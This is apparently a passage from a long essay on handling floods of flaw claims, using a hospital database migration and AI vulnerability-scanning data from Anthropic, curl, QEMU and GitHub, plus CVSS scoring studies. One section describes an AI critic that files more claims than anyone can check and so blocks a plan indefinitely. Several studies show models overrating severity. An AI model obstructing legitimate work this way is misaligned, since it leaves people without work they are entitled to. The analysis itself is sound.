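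The test needs plenty of false claims, because precision depends mainly on how often the adjudicator upholds those. An adjudicator that upholds 5% of false claims has about a 1-in-20 chance of correctly rejecting all 60 in a test. A perfect score on 60 would therefore be fairly strong evidence that its rate is below 5%, while a perfect score on 10 would be very weak evidence. The hospital should mix the test claims with real ones so that the adjudicator can't take special care over them. Deliberate flaws also tend to be more clear-cut than natural ones, so an adjudicator may do worse in practice than it did in the test.

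Nobody can plant a known answer to a forecast like claim C, but some of the hospital's past forecasts may have known answers. When the hospital introduced barcode scanners, somebody probably predicted that night staff would stop using them, and the scanning records show whether they did. The head pharmacist could ask the AI adjudicator and the two ward managers to judge a dozen such predictions without telling them what happened. The managers should get predictions about wards they have never worked on, since they may otherwise remember the answers.

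## More claims than anyone can check

Even a well-tested adjudicator needs time for each claim, and AI critics can now allege flaws much faster than people can check them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and it publishes running totals of what happens to the findings. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic gave these figures:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
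| Models produced candidates | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| The firms judged valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Maintainers received reports | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had been through the outside review, so the rows are not successive stages. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, with a warning that they may contain false positives. It also says it has yet to report many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity.

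The backlog is growing. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported totals of over 29,000 candidates and approximately 6,000 reviews. Within about a month, the models had added nearly 9,000 candidates while people had reviewed a few hundred. The outside firms have not looked at 31,590 of the candidates, and reviewing those at four hours each would keep more than 60 people busy for a year.

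### What a 94% validity rate leaves out

If the 94.2% also held for the unreviewed candidates, nearly 30,000 of them would be real. When the total was about 23,000, eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* included a similar projection of nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities if the rates found so far held.

The results for the reviewed candidates would apply to the rest only if the two groups were similar. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, and the security company Echo cautioned in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) that an earlier set of 1,900 reviews was unlikely to be a random sample. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the candidates also include every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage. If only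 30% of the unreviewed candidates are real, that makes about 9,500 real ones rather than 30,000.

Checking a random sample of 100 unreviewed candidates would give the true rate to within about ten percentage points, with perhaps only 400 hours of work. A hospital with 1,000 claims about its migration plan could do the same before deciding how many checkers to hire.

Anthropic's rate counts real bugs as valid even if somebody had already reported them or the maintainers probably won't fix them, for example because programs rarely reach the faulty code. So the rate mostly measures whether flaws exist, and is a much weaker measure of whether they are relevant. The difference can be large. In the batch of 45 reports curl received in November, 91% described a real defect but only 11% described a vulnerability by the project's standard.

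Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reviewed the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419, together 28% of the entries. Garrity asked how the 94.2% figure accounts for these. The ledger also marks only 217 findings as fixed, compared with 629 on the dashboard.

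Claims can become outdated before anyone checks them. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Similarly, a planner may rewrite the rollback script before anyone checks claim A, so a checker should first confirm that the claim still applies to the current plan.

### Better reports take longer to check

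At the start of 2026 curl was still receiving so many worthless reports that it stopped paying for them (LWN, 2026). *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the change in the reports to around March. In April Stenberg wrote on LinkedIn that the worthless reports had gone and that frequent good ones were putting his team "under serious load", as the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen reported. curl received a report every 50 hours on average in 2025, and one every day by April 2026.

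According to Elektroniktidningen, 15–16% of the reports in April were confirmed vulnerabilities and another 30% were lesser bugs. More than half therefore led to neither, though few were nonsense. One common reason, according to Stenberg, is that people report behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. The share of lesser bugs then rose, averaging about 43% in 2026 before the November batch, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities in that batch was 11%, below the year's average.

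Better reports didn't save the maintainers time. A report about a function that doesn't exist takes minutes to dismiss, but someone has to understand a plausible one. In his October slides, Stenberg says each report takes hours to days, and the better ones take longer. The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so that its maintainers could rest.

QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another, has had similar trouble. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes a report of nearly 4,000 words that came with a test program written for it. After reading for a while, a developer could work out that the receiving program shuts down if someone tampers with the data while a running virtual machine moves between hosts. Bennée found the text persuasive but couldn't tell whether the problem was critical, and thought a specialist in moving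 virtual machines would have to decide. The test program already demonstrated the problem, so expert time went to judging its relevance.

The reports sent to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, are mostly sound, but the same ones arrive repeatedly because many researchers run similar tools on the same code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, the kernel's security list went from receiving two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day over two years. Because the list was private, reporters couldn't see what others had already sent. The kernel's rules now treat bugs found with AI as public and require a verified way to reproduce them. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who leads the project, suggested in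 November 2026 that the worst of the flood of AI-prompted patches may be over.

Duplicate claims will probably be harder to spot in plans than in software. Two reports of the same software bug usually point to the same function. With a plan, one critic may say that a rollback loses orders, while another says that the hospital relies too much on a paper log at night. Someone has to understand the plan to see that both are worried about the same missing orders.

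### Thousands of findings cut to 99

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, have tried checking AI findings before maintainers see them. In a pilot codenamed MDASH, they turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

Much of the filtering is automatic, and people do the rest. MeriTalk's *Microsoft Offers Government Access to AI Security Scanner* explains that one group of AI agents looks for particular kinds of weakness, and a second group weighs the evidence for and against each suspected flaw. The system then merges duplicates and, where it can, demonstrates that an attacker could use the flaw. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), says that GitHub's security researchers removed more duplicates, and then seven Microsoft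 researchers confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a repair. They spent about two days on each project, which is somewhere between one and seven hours per report, depending on how many of the seven were working at a time.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws. That is a much better rate than the 629 patches for Anthropic's 5,087 reports, but the comparison favours the pilot, because its six projects already received money for security work, while Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects. GitHub's own security team also checks every report by hand before sending it. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), the team attributes its 95% fix rate to these checks and its help with repairs. It tries to deal with false positives itself rather than leave them to maintainers.

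A high fix rate doesn't show how many real flaws the filter discarded. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of the rejected findings as carefully as the 99 were checked. A hospital that lets an AI system throw out most claims before the head pharmacist sees them should set aside some hours for this check.

### Which claim to check first

Medical staff use triage to decide which patients to treat first, and a judge with too many claims can do something similar with a short calculation. For each claim, the judge estimates

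$$\text{priority} = \frac{p \times L}{h}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the flaw is real, $L$ the loss that the hospital would avoid by learning this in time, and $h$ the hours needed to check. The judge starts with the highest value.

$L$ is usually smaller than the worst outcome. Losing a night's orders might cost the hospital $400,000, but only if it has to roll back. If the chance of a rollback is 10%, then $L$ for claim A is $40,000. The judge should also subtract the cost of the repair, which is small enough to ignore here. With invented but plausible figures, the three claims compare as follows:

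| Claim | $p$ | $L$ | $h$ | Priority, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rollback loses orders | 50% | $40,000 | 4 | $5,000 |
| B: liquid doses misread | 10% | $1,000,000 | 2 | $50,000 |
| C: night staff skip the double-check | 70% | $30,000 | 40 | $525 |

The head pharmacist should check B, then A, then C. Sorting the claims by how likely they are to be true would give the opposite order. B would stay first unless its probability fell below 1%, so the pharmacist doesn't need to know whether it is 5% or 15%.

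However, the claims affect each other's priorities. Claim C matters more if claim B is true, so the loss in claim C's row has to go up if B remains unresolved. Claim A also affects how much the other doubts matter. The hospital may be willing to leave several of them unresolved because it expects to be able to restore the old database. If claim A is true, it can't do that safely, and the $40,000 doesn't account for this.

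Quick checks can save many hours. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 claims, of which 50 are real, and a full check takes half an hour. Checking every claim fully takes 500 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim first, to see whether the named script exists and the plan still contains the step, takes about 83 hours. If that removes 80% of the spurious claims and none of the real ones, 240 claims remain and the total falls to about 203 hours. But if the quick check also discards one real claim in ten, the hospital misses five flaws.

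Stenberg says the curl team could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions below "high" severity. Since 26 October, the team has asked people to report these lesser flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Reports of serious flaws stay private and get immediate attention. When a report of one of curl's worst flaws in years arrived on 15 September, the team confirmed it within hours.

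That report came from Anthropic's scanning service, which also sent the 45 mostly trivial reports in November. A judge who had learned to ignore a critic with an 11% success rate would have ignored the source of the year's most important report. A critic's record should affect $p$, but when the possible loss is large, even a small $p$ can justify checking the claim.

### Where the probabilities could come from

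The easiest starting point is how often similar claims have turned out to be true. If the hospital's IT department has converted databases ten times and misread a unit once, 10% is a reasonable first guess for claim B. The critic's record on the same kind of claim can raise or lower that guess, if someone has kept one.

The judge must be clear about what the probability refers to. VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The flaws were real, but hardly any had led to an attack. Discounting claim B in a similar way would be a serious mistake, because a software vulnerability does harm only when an attacker uses it, whereas a faulty conversion program would misread liquid doses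 even if nobody meant harm.

Claims like C have no close precedent at this hospital, so the head pharmacist could ask several forecasters how likely each one is, as a percentage. These might be ward managers, outsiders with a good forecasting record or AI systems, which can produce estimates for hundreds of claims in the time a person needs for one. Each should answer before seeing the others' figures. The hospital can score them afterwards with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happened and 0.49 if it didn't.

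Acting on a forecast can make it impossible to score. If the forecasters give claim C a high probability and the hospital redesigns the double-check in response, nobody will ever learn whether night staff would have bypassed the original, so forecasters who raise false alarms would never be caught. For claims that can be checked, the hospital can instead ask forecasters to predict what a full check would find. It then fully checks a random tenth of the claims, including some that everyone thinks are spurious, and scores the forecasters on those. Claim C can't be checked this way, so the hospital has to rely on how well they forecast other things.

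### Repairing without a verdict

Some claims will still be unresolved when the hospital has to decide. Suppose the critic adds claim D, that the new database occasionally files an order under the wrong patient when several hundred people use it at once. Two days of tests with simulated users produce no failure, and the vendor needs three weeks to investigate. The head pharmacist estimates a 5% chance that the flaw is real and a $2 million loss if it is. The hospital could spend $20,000 on extra pharmacists to compare every order with the patient's chart until the vendor has an answer.

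Doing nothing has an expected cost of

$$0.05 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$100{,}000$$

which is five times the cost of the repair. If the extra pharmacists would catch every misfiled order, hiring them is worthwhile as long as the chance of the flaw is above 1%. The hospital doesn't need to know whether claim D is true, and the pharmacist can leave the verdict as "unresolved" and pay for the repair anyway.

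The same figures also limit how much a test could be worth. If a perfect test existed, the hospital could pay for it and then buy the repair only in the 5% of cases where the flaw was real, for an expected repair cost of $1,000. Testing first is therefore cheaper than repairing without a test only if the test costs less than $19,000.

The curl maintainers made such a repair on 8 December 2025, after someone reported that curl could wrongly accept a website's security certificate if the site's name began with a dot. They also added tests for the fault. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that rules on disputes over whether a fault counts as a vulnerability. On 24 June 2026, more than six months after the fix, MITRE agreed with the maintainers that this one did not.

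Repairs carry risks too. In the November batch, one proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. If the repair for claim D had a 1% chance of causing a $2 million loss, its expected cost would double to $40,000. The repair would still be worth making, but the break-even probability would rise to 2%. A hospital that repaired everything a critic mentioned would also end up with a plan that nobody had reviewed as a whole.

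### Who has to prove what

The hospital should choose a default for unresolved claims before Friday, when it would have to decide under pressure. The simplest is that the plan stands unless the critic proves a flaw. This puts the *burden of proof* on the critic, which is reasonable when mistakes are easy to correct. But flaws that are hard to demonstrate get through, however harmful they are. A planner could also exploit the rule by delivering the plan on Friday afternoon, when there's no time left to prove anything. The hospital can prevent that by setting a minimum number of checking hours, which start only once the plan is complete.

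The opposite default stops the plan until somebody refutes the claim. It sounds safer, but delay costs money too. If postponing the migration costs $150,000, stopping for claim D is more expensive than letting the plan stand, at an expected $100,000, and much more expensive than the $20,000 repair. Stopping would beat letting the plan stand only if the chance of the flaw were above 7.5%. (A hospital may reasonably refuse to put a price on an overdose, but delaying a migration can harm patients as well, for instance if the old system is failing.)

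If any unresolved claim stops the plan by default, a critic could easily block it by filing more claims than anyone can check. Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan costing $315 produced 3,560 findings, about nine cents each. Reviewing them at half an hour apiece would cost $128,000. Suppose the hospital has 40 hours a week for checking, enough for 80 claims. A critic that files 100 new claims every week, for about $9, would always leave at least 20 unresolved, and the migration would never start, even if every claim were false. An honest critic that reports every slight doubt would have the same effect. Bennée mentions one person who filed 120 seemingly valid issues with QEMU within a few minutes.

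The hospital can limit critics' power to stop the plan without limiting what they may report. It might let each critic hold up the plan with no more than three claims at a time, so that the critic has to choose its strongest ones. Each hold would expire after two days unless the critic produced new evidence. The head pharmacist should estimate the possible loss, because a critic making its own estimate would have reason to say that every flaw could cause a fatal overdose.

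Under a third default, the planner must answer any specific flaw claim that the critic supports with some checkable evidence. The planner has to either repair the plan or produce evidence against the claim. This makes good use of the planner's knowledge, and an AI planner can respond to hundreds of claims. But a fluent answer can still be wrong, so an answer should count only if it includes something the judge can check, such as a test result. If the planner has no such answer, the affected part of the plan waits while the rest goes ahead.

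The evidence required of critics has to suit the kind of claim they make. The kernel's requirement of a verified reproduction works for software bugs, but if applied to plans, it would exclude every forecast, including claim C. For forecasts, the hospital could accept figures from similar wards elsewhere.

### Starting with steps that can be undone

Part of a plan can often go ahead while a claim about it is unresolved. If claim B were still open on Friday, the hospital could move the records for tablets and leave liquid medicines in the old database for another week. Running two systems is awkward and can cause errors of its own, but it keeps the disputed records out of use. For claim D, the hospital could begin with two wards, which would have too few users to trigger the alleged fault, and add more as the vendor's investigation progresses.

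The order of steps matters as much as their size. Copying records changes nothing that staff rely on, so it can go ahead despite almost any doubt. Switching the wards over is harder to reverse, and deleting the old database can't be undone. Putting the irreversible steps last gives the judge more time to resolve claims before they matter. The judge should still ask for evidence that a step described as reversible can be reversed. In the pharmacy plan, the Saturday switch is supposed to be reversible because of the rollback script, but claim A contradicts this.

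### Keeping a record of unanswered doubts

Safety engineers call a recorded challenge to a safety case a *defeater*. They attach it to the claim it would undermine, so that anyone who relies on that claim can see it. Someone may later refute the challenge or change the design to remove it. If neither happens, the people responsible can record that they accept the remaining doubt, and why.

For claim D, the entry would name the new database and the condition, several hundred simultaneous users. It would also record that two days of simulated use produced no failure, that the extra pharmacists are there because of this doubt, and that the vendor's answer is due in three weeks. Without the entry, a manager trying to save money could send the pharmacists home after a quiet first week.

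Writing a doubt down doesn't mean anyone will return to it. Bennée reports that nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues concern neglected parts of the code, so probably nobody will ever work on them, even though someone has sorted them. Each entry in the hospital's record therefore needs a named person, a date and a condition for reopening it. In curl's public tracker, anyone can get an assessment reconsidered by arguing convincingly against it.

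A reviewer also has to consider the unresolved claims together. If ten claims are independent and each has a 5% chance of being real, there is a 40% chance that at least one is real. Someone who considers them one at a time could dismiss each as unlikely and approve the plan despite that risk.

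## Estimating how serious a flaw is

The priority calculation for claims A, B and C used invented losses, which a real hospital would have to estimate. Security teams have rated software vulnerabilities on a common scale for about twenty years, so there is fairly good evidence of how consistently people can make such estimates.

### Eight answers and a formula

The common scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit, maintains the scale and publishes the method. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions, called base metrics, and each answer except the one on scope has a fixed weight.

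| Base metric | Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close must the attacker get? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
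| User interaction (UI) | Must somebody else do something first? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Can the harm spread to parts of the system under separate security control? | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much restricted information leaks? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much can the attacker alter? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far can the attacker disrupt the service? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

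If scope is unchanged, the calculation is

$$\text{ISS} = 1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \text{ISS}$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The score is impact plus exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If impact is zero, so is the score. If scope changes, impact becomes $7.52(\text{ISS}-0.029) - 3.25(\text{ISS}-0.02)^{15}$, the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5, and the analyst multiplies the total by 1.08 before capping it. A score up to 3.9 counts as Low, up to 6.9 as Medium, up to 8.9 as High and anything above that as Critical.

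The weights come from expert opinion, not measurements of harm. A committee sorted real vulnerabilities into the four levels, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to find numbers that would reproduce its ratings. The US standards agency NIST checked the fit in *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, which found that the scores are on average 0.13 points away from the closest scoring system that agrees completely with the experts' recorded opinions. The formula therefore represents those opinions well, but a flaw scored 8 does not necessarily do twice the harm of one scored 4.

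The CVSS base score is meant to measure severity, not risk. The analyst assumes that an attacker has already found the flaw and considers the reasonable worst case, so the score doesn't reflect how likely an attack is. Optional temporal and environmental scores can adjust it for factors such as whether working attack code exists or what protections an organisation has. FIRST leaves financial losses and threats to life outside CVSS and tells users to consider them separately.

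### A curl bug scored 9.8 and then 3.3

In July 2019 someone reported a bug in the curl option that sets how long to wait before retrying a failed transfer. The program multiplies the number of seconds by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and a large enough number overflows. In an example from Stenberg's *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), a user who asks for a wait of 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds, about 585 million years, gets one of 384 milliseconds. (Stenberg writes 384 seconds, but the arithmetic gives milliseconds.) Stenberg considered the bug to have no security consequences and fixed it within weeks.

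Four years later the bug appeared in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2020-19909. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored it 9.8. Stenberg recounts in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) that when he objected, NVD said it had found very little information and that its policy in such cases is to assume the worst. It offered to change five of its eight answers.

NVD originally rated the bug as exploitable over the network, with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user. It rated all three impacts high and scope unchanged. The revision kept the answers on complexity, user interaction and scope but changed the other five. Making those changes one at a time, and keeping each one, shows how much each matters.

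| Change | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5.873 | 3.887 | 9.8 |
| Confidentiality from high to none | 5.177 | 3.887 | 9.1 |
| Integrity from high to none | 3.595 | 3.887 | 7.5 |
| Availability from high to low | 1.412 | 3.887 | 5.3 |
| Attack vector from network to local | 1.412 | 2.515 | 4.0 |
| Privileges required from none to low | 1.412 | 1.835 | 3.3 |

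The three impact answers account for 4.5 of the 6.5 points. Correcting only the first would have left the bug rated Critical, because two high impacts score nearly as high as three in this formula.

Stenberg rejected the premise of the new calculation, so he didn't check it closely. If the availability rating also drops from low to none, the impact is zero and the score falls from 3.3 to 0. MITRE, which manages the catalogue, refused to withdraw the entry, arguing that retrying much more often than the user asked could overload a service. The two sides disagreed about whether the bug mattered to security at all, so a score of 3.3 looks like a compromise on a different question, how severe the bug was.

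NVD's worst-case rule also means that the vaguest reports can get the highest scores. For example, NVD records that another organisation answered that an attacker needed local access to exploit CVE-2019-19169, while NVD answered "network" because its analyst lacked information. A head pharmacist who doesn't know whether nurses would notice a wrong dose would do better to write down "unknown" and give two ratings, one assuming they would notice and one assuming they wouldn't.

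### Version 4.0 and who does the scoring

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists the changes in CVSS 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023. FIRST removed the scope metric, and analysts now rate the harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that must hold in the target before an attack can work. The user interaction metric now distinguishes a victim who only opens a page from one who must take a specific action, such as dismissing a warning.

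Version 4.0 also replaces the single formula. It sorts combinations of answers into 270 groups that experts have ranked, then adjusts the score within each group. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the base score assumes the most severe values for threats and for the user's environment unless somebody supplies better information. Labels show which information a score includes, such as CVSS-B for a base score alone and CVSS-BT for one that adds threat information. A supplemental metric records whether people could be injured, but it doesn't change the score, so an organisation that wants injuries to count has to include them in its environmental answers.

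NVD now displays CVSS version 4.0 scores, as its *CVSS v4.0 Official Support* explains, but it may no longer analyse every vulnerability. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a hostile opinion piece and so weak evidence, says NIST decided on 15 April 2026 to replace universal analysis with tiers. If that is right, users will depend more on scores from software makers and the other organisations that assign CVE numbers. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) studies how those scores differ from NVD's and from one another. It also cites work in which language models learned individual organisations' scoring patterns with over 70% accuracy, so some of the disagreement may come from each organisation's scoring habits.

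### Asking the same people twice

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years, to find out whether individual analysts agree. Each person rated four common vulnerabilities out of a set of eight. The researchers concentrated on attack vector, user interaction and scope, the metrics that experienced users had told them caused arguments.

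One vulnerability let a malicious document take over Adobe Acrobat. About 60% of participants called the attack local, because the flaw is in software on the victim's computer, and about 40% called it a network attack, because the document arrives over the internet. Answers about scope also split roughly 60 to 40 for all five vulnerabilities the team examined, which suggests that the answers had little to do with the vulnerability. One participant wrote that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses".

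Participants also disagreed about stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page that then runs in visitors' browsers. Under FIRST's guidance, visiting the page counts as user interaction, but only 58% of participants agreed. Suppose anyone can exploit such a flaw over the network, with low impacts on confidentiality and integrity. It scores 5.4 (Medium) if interaction is required and scope is unchanged, and 7.2 (High) if interaction is not required and scope is changed.

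Years of experience made no measurable difference to how well people scored. Those who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. 27 went up and 24 went down, so people hadn't become generally stricter or more lenient. But the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases, and two of the four were cases of a missing precaution, which some participants didn't regard as a vulnerability at all. Ratings of ordinary vulnerabilities probably change less often.

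Wunder and colleagues also found that 56% of participants used CVSS in risk assessments, although FIRST emphasises that CVSS doesn't measure risk. Only 55% used the optional scores at work.

A hospital can expect at least as much disagreement, because its raters will have less practice and no official documentation. Two people should therefore rate each important claim separately and compare their individual answers before they look at the totals. They may find, for example, that they disagree about whether a nurse would notice a wrong dose, and then they know what to find out next. If they compared only their totals, a 6 and an 8, they might settle on 7 without learning why they differed.

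### Language models as scorers

More recent studies have mostly tested language models instead of people. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose models score more than 31,000 short descriptions of vulnerabilities. The best model, GPT-5, got about 79% of the individual answers right, which is an average of 1.7 wrong answers out of every eight.

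Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, used a more realistic task, giving eight models, most of them small or several years old, 240 full reports from Huntr, a site that pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. The reporter and the software's maintainers had already agreed on the CVSS answers for each report. With the best prompts, the models got the severity level right 49.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for rating every report Medium. Most of their mistakes were ratings that were too high. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports, and when the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports.

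The explanation Feng and colleagues offer also applies to plans. One plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high rating, but a low rating requires evidence that no such route exists, which reports rarely contain. In one report, an attacker could overwrite files, and the reporter mentioned what else this might make possible. The agreed rating for confidentiality was "none" because nothing had leaked, but every usable rating from the models was "high".

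Feng and colleagues tried a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. In one of them, a website let users change an account's email address without entering a password. Claude reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account, and it scored the flaw 6.1. The reporter hadn't claimed that this attack was possible. After another model rewrote the report to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effects, Claude scored the flaw 4.2. The published scores for the same flaw are 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5 at NVD, so it's hard to say which of Claude's scores was better. Somebody has to decide how much of a chain of possible consequences the rating should include.

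Some models also get the arithmetic wrong. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) found that the score one small model wrote matched the score implied by its own eight answers only 3.4% of the time. Calculating the severity level from those answers raised the level's accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%, but the average error in the score grew from 1.58 to 2.08 points. The model may have estimated the overall score better than the details behind it.

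None of this establishes whether models now rate severity better or worse than people do. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of 23 studies, found no controlled comparison with human analysts. It also found that models match published scores more closely when they assess one metric at a time.

### Claude's ratings and human reviewers'

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026), published by Anthropic, contains the largest comparison involving a recent model. Professional reviewers checked 198 vulnerability reports by hand. They gave exactly the same severity level as Claude in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic had sent them the bugs it considered most severe, so the result reveals little about Claude's ratings of minor ones. If the reviewers saw Claude's rating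 before choosing their own, that would have raised the agreement.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had a similar comparison for 1,868 findings in its public ledger. Rows show Claude's rating and columns show the outside security firm's.

| | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude: High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
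| Claude: Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Claude: Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's ratings exactly matched the firms' for 88% of findings. Someone who called every finding High would have matched 65%, so Claude's ratings contain a good deal of information. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.78.

But Claude was much less reliable at the top of the scale. The firms agreed with only 170 of its 302 Critical ratings (56%) and rated 14 of the 302 flaws Low. When Claude and the firms disagreed, Claude's rating was higher three times out of four. Claude rarely missed a critical flaw, though. Of the 189 findings the firms rated Critical, it rated all but five Critical or High. A hospital could reasonably use a rater like this to decide which findings people should look at first, as long as the hospital didn't treat a Critical rating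 as settled.

The ledger probably makes Claude look better at judging severity than it is. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 findings that Claude had rated High or Critical. Of the 1,587 that proved real, reviewers confirmed 1,094 (69%) as High or Critical. The corresponding share in the ledger table is 96%. Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious flaws, so many that reviewers downgraded may never have reached the ledger. Claude may have improved in the meantime, and the ledger includes findings from several models, which could also explain some of the gap.

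Ledger entries can also include a rating from the software's maintainer. Anthropic says that maintainers often have their own rules, so one may rate a flaw critical and another may rate a similar flaw low. Anthropic also says that the firms consider this context when Claude can't. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating in a disagreement, with exceptions such as flaws that attackers are already using. If a firm changes its rating, Anthropic shows the new one beside the original.

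The security company VulnCheck complains that the ledger gives only the levels, not the CVSS answers. Outsiders therefore can't tell why Claude called 14 flaws Critical that the firms called Low. Claude may have overestimated the damage, or it may have assumed that attackers could reach code that they can't. The second mistake would be much easier to correct.

### Likelihood and action

A CVSS score doesn't measure how likely an attack is, so FIRST also maintains the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Each day, a statistical model trained on records of past attacks estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. A flaw can score 9.8 for severity but have an EPSS probability below 1%, perhaps because few people use the software.

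Analysts use the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, to decide how to respond to a flaw rather than to give it a numerical score. In CISA's version, an analyst works through a decision tree with questions about whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much the attack would affect essential services and public well-being. Each path ends in one of four instructions, ranging from "Track" (keep an eye on the flaw) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible).

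EPSS has no equivalent for plans, because nobody keeps a large record of which flaws in hospital migrations later caused trouble. A decision tree is easier to copy. The head pharmacist could first ask whether the flaw could injure a patient. If it couldn't, the hospital records it and goes ahead. If it could, the pharmacist asks whether staff would reliably notice in time. If they would, the hospital adds a safeguard and goes ahead. If they wouldn't, or nobody knows, the hospital delays that step. The tree also lets two people who disagree about an answer see at once whether their disagreement affects what the hospital does.

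### Why multiplying ratings can mislead

CVSS rates flaws that an attacker could exploit, but most flaws in plans don't involve an attacker. *Failure mode and effects analysis*, which engineers use for products and procedures, fits better. A team goes through a process step by step and lists the ways each step could fail. It rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where a high number means people are unlikely to catch the failure in time. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number.

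Suppose one failure gets 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, and another gets 3, 4 and 4. Their priority numbers are

$$9 \times 2 \times 2 = 36 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3 \times 4 \times 4 = 48$$

If 9 means that a patient could die and 3 means that staff lose an hour, few hospitals would want to deal with the second failure first.

Multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning because they are ranks. On many occurrence scales, each step up means the failure is several times more frequent, so the ratings behave more like logarithms, which combine by addition. Adding the ratings here gives 13 and 11, which reverses the order that multiplying gave. Addition isn't reliable either, because a step on the severity scale may not matter as much as a step on the others, or may matter more. In 2019 the car industry's main handbook replaced the priority number with a table that gives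 most weight to severity.

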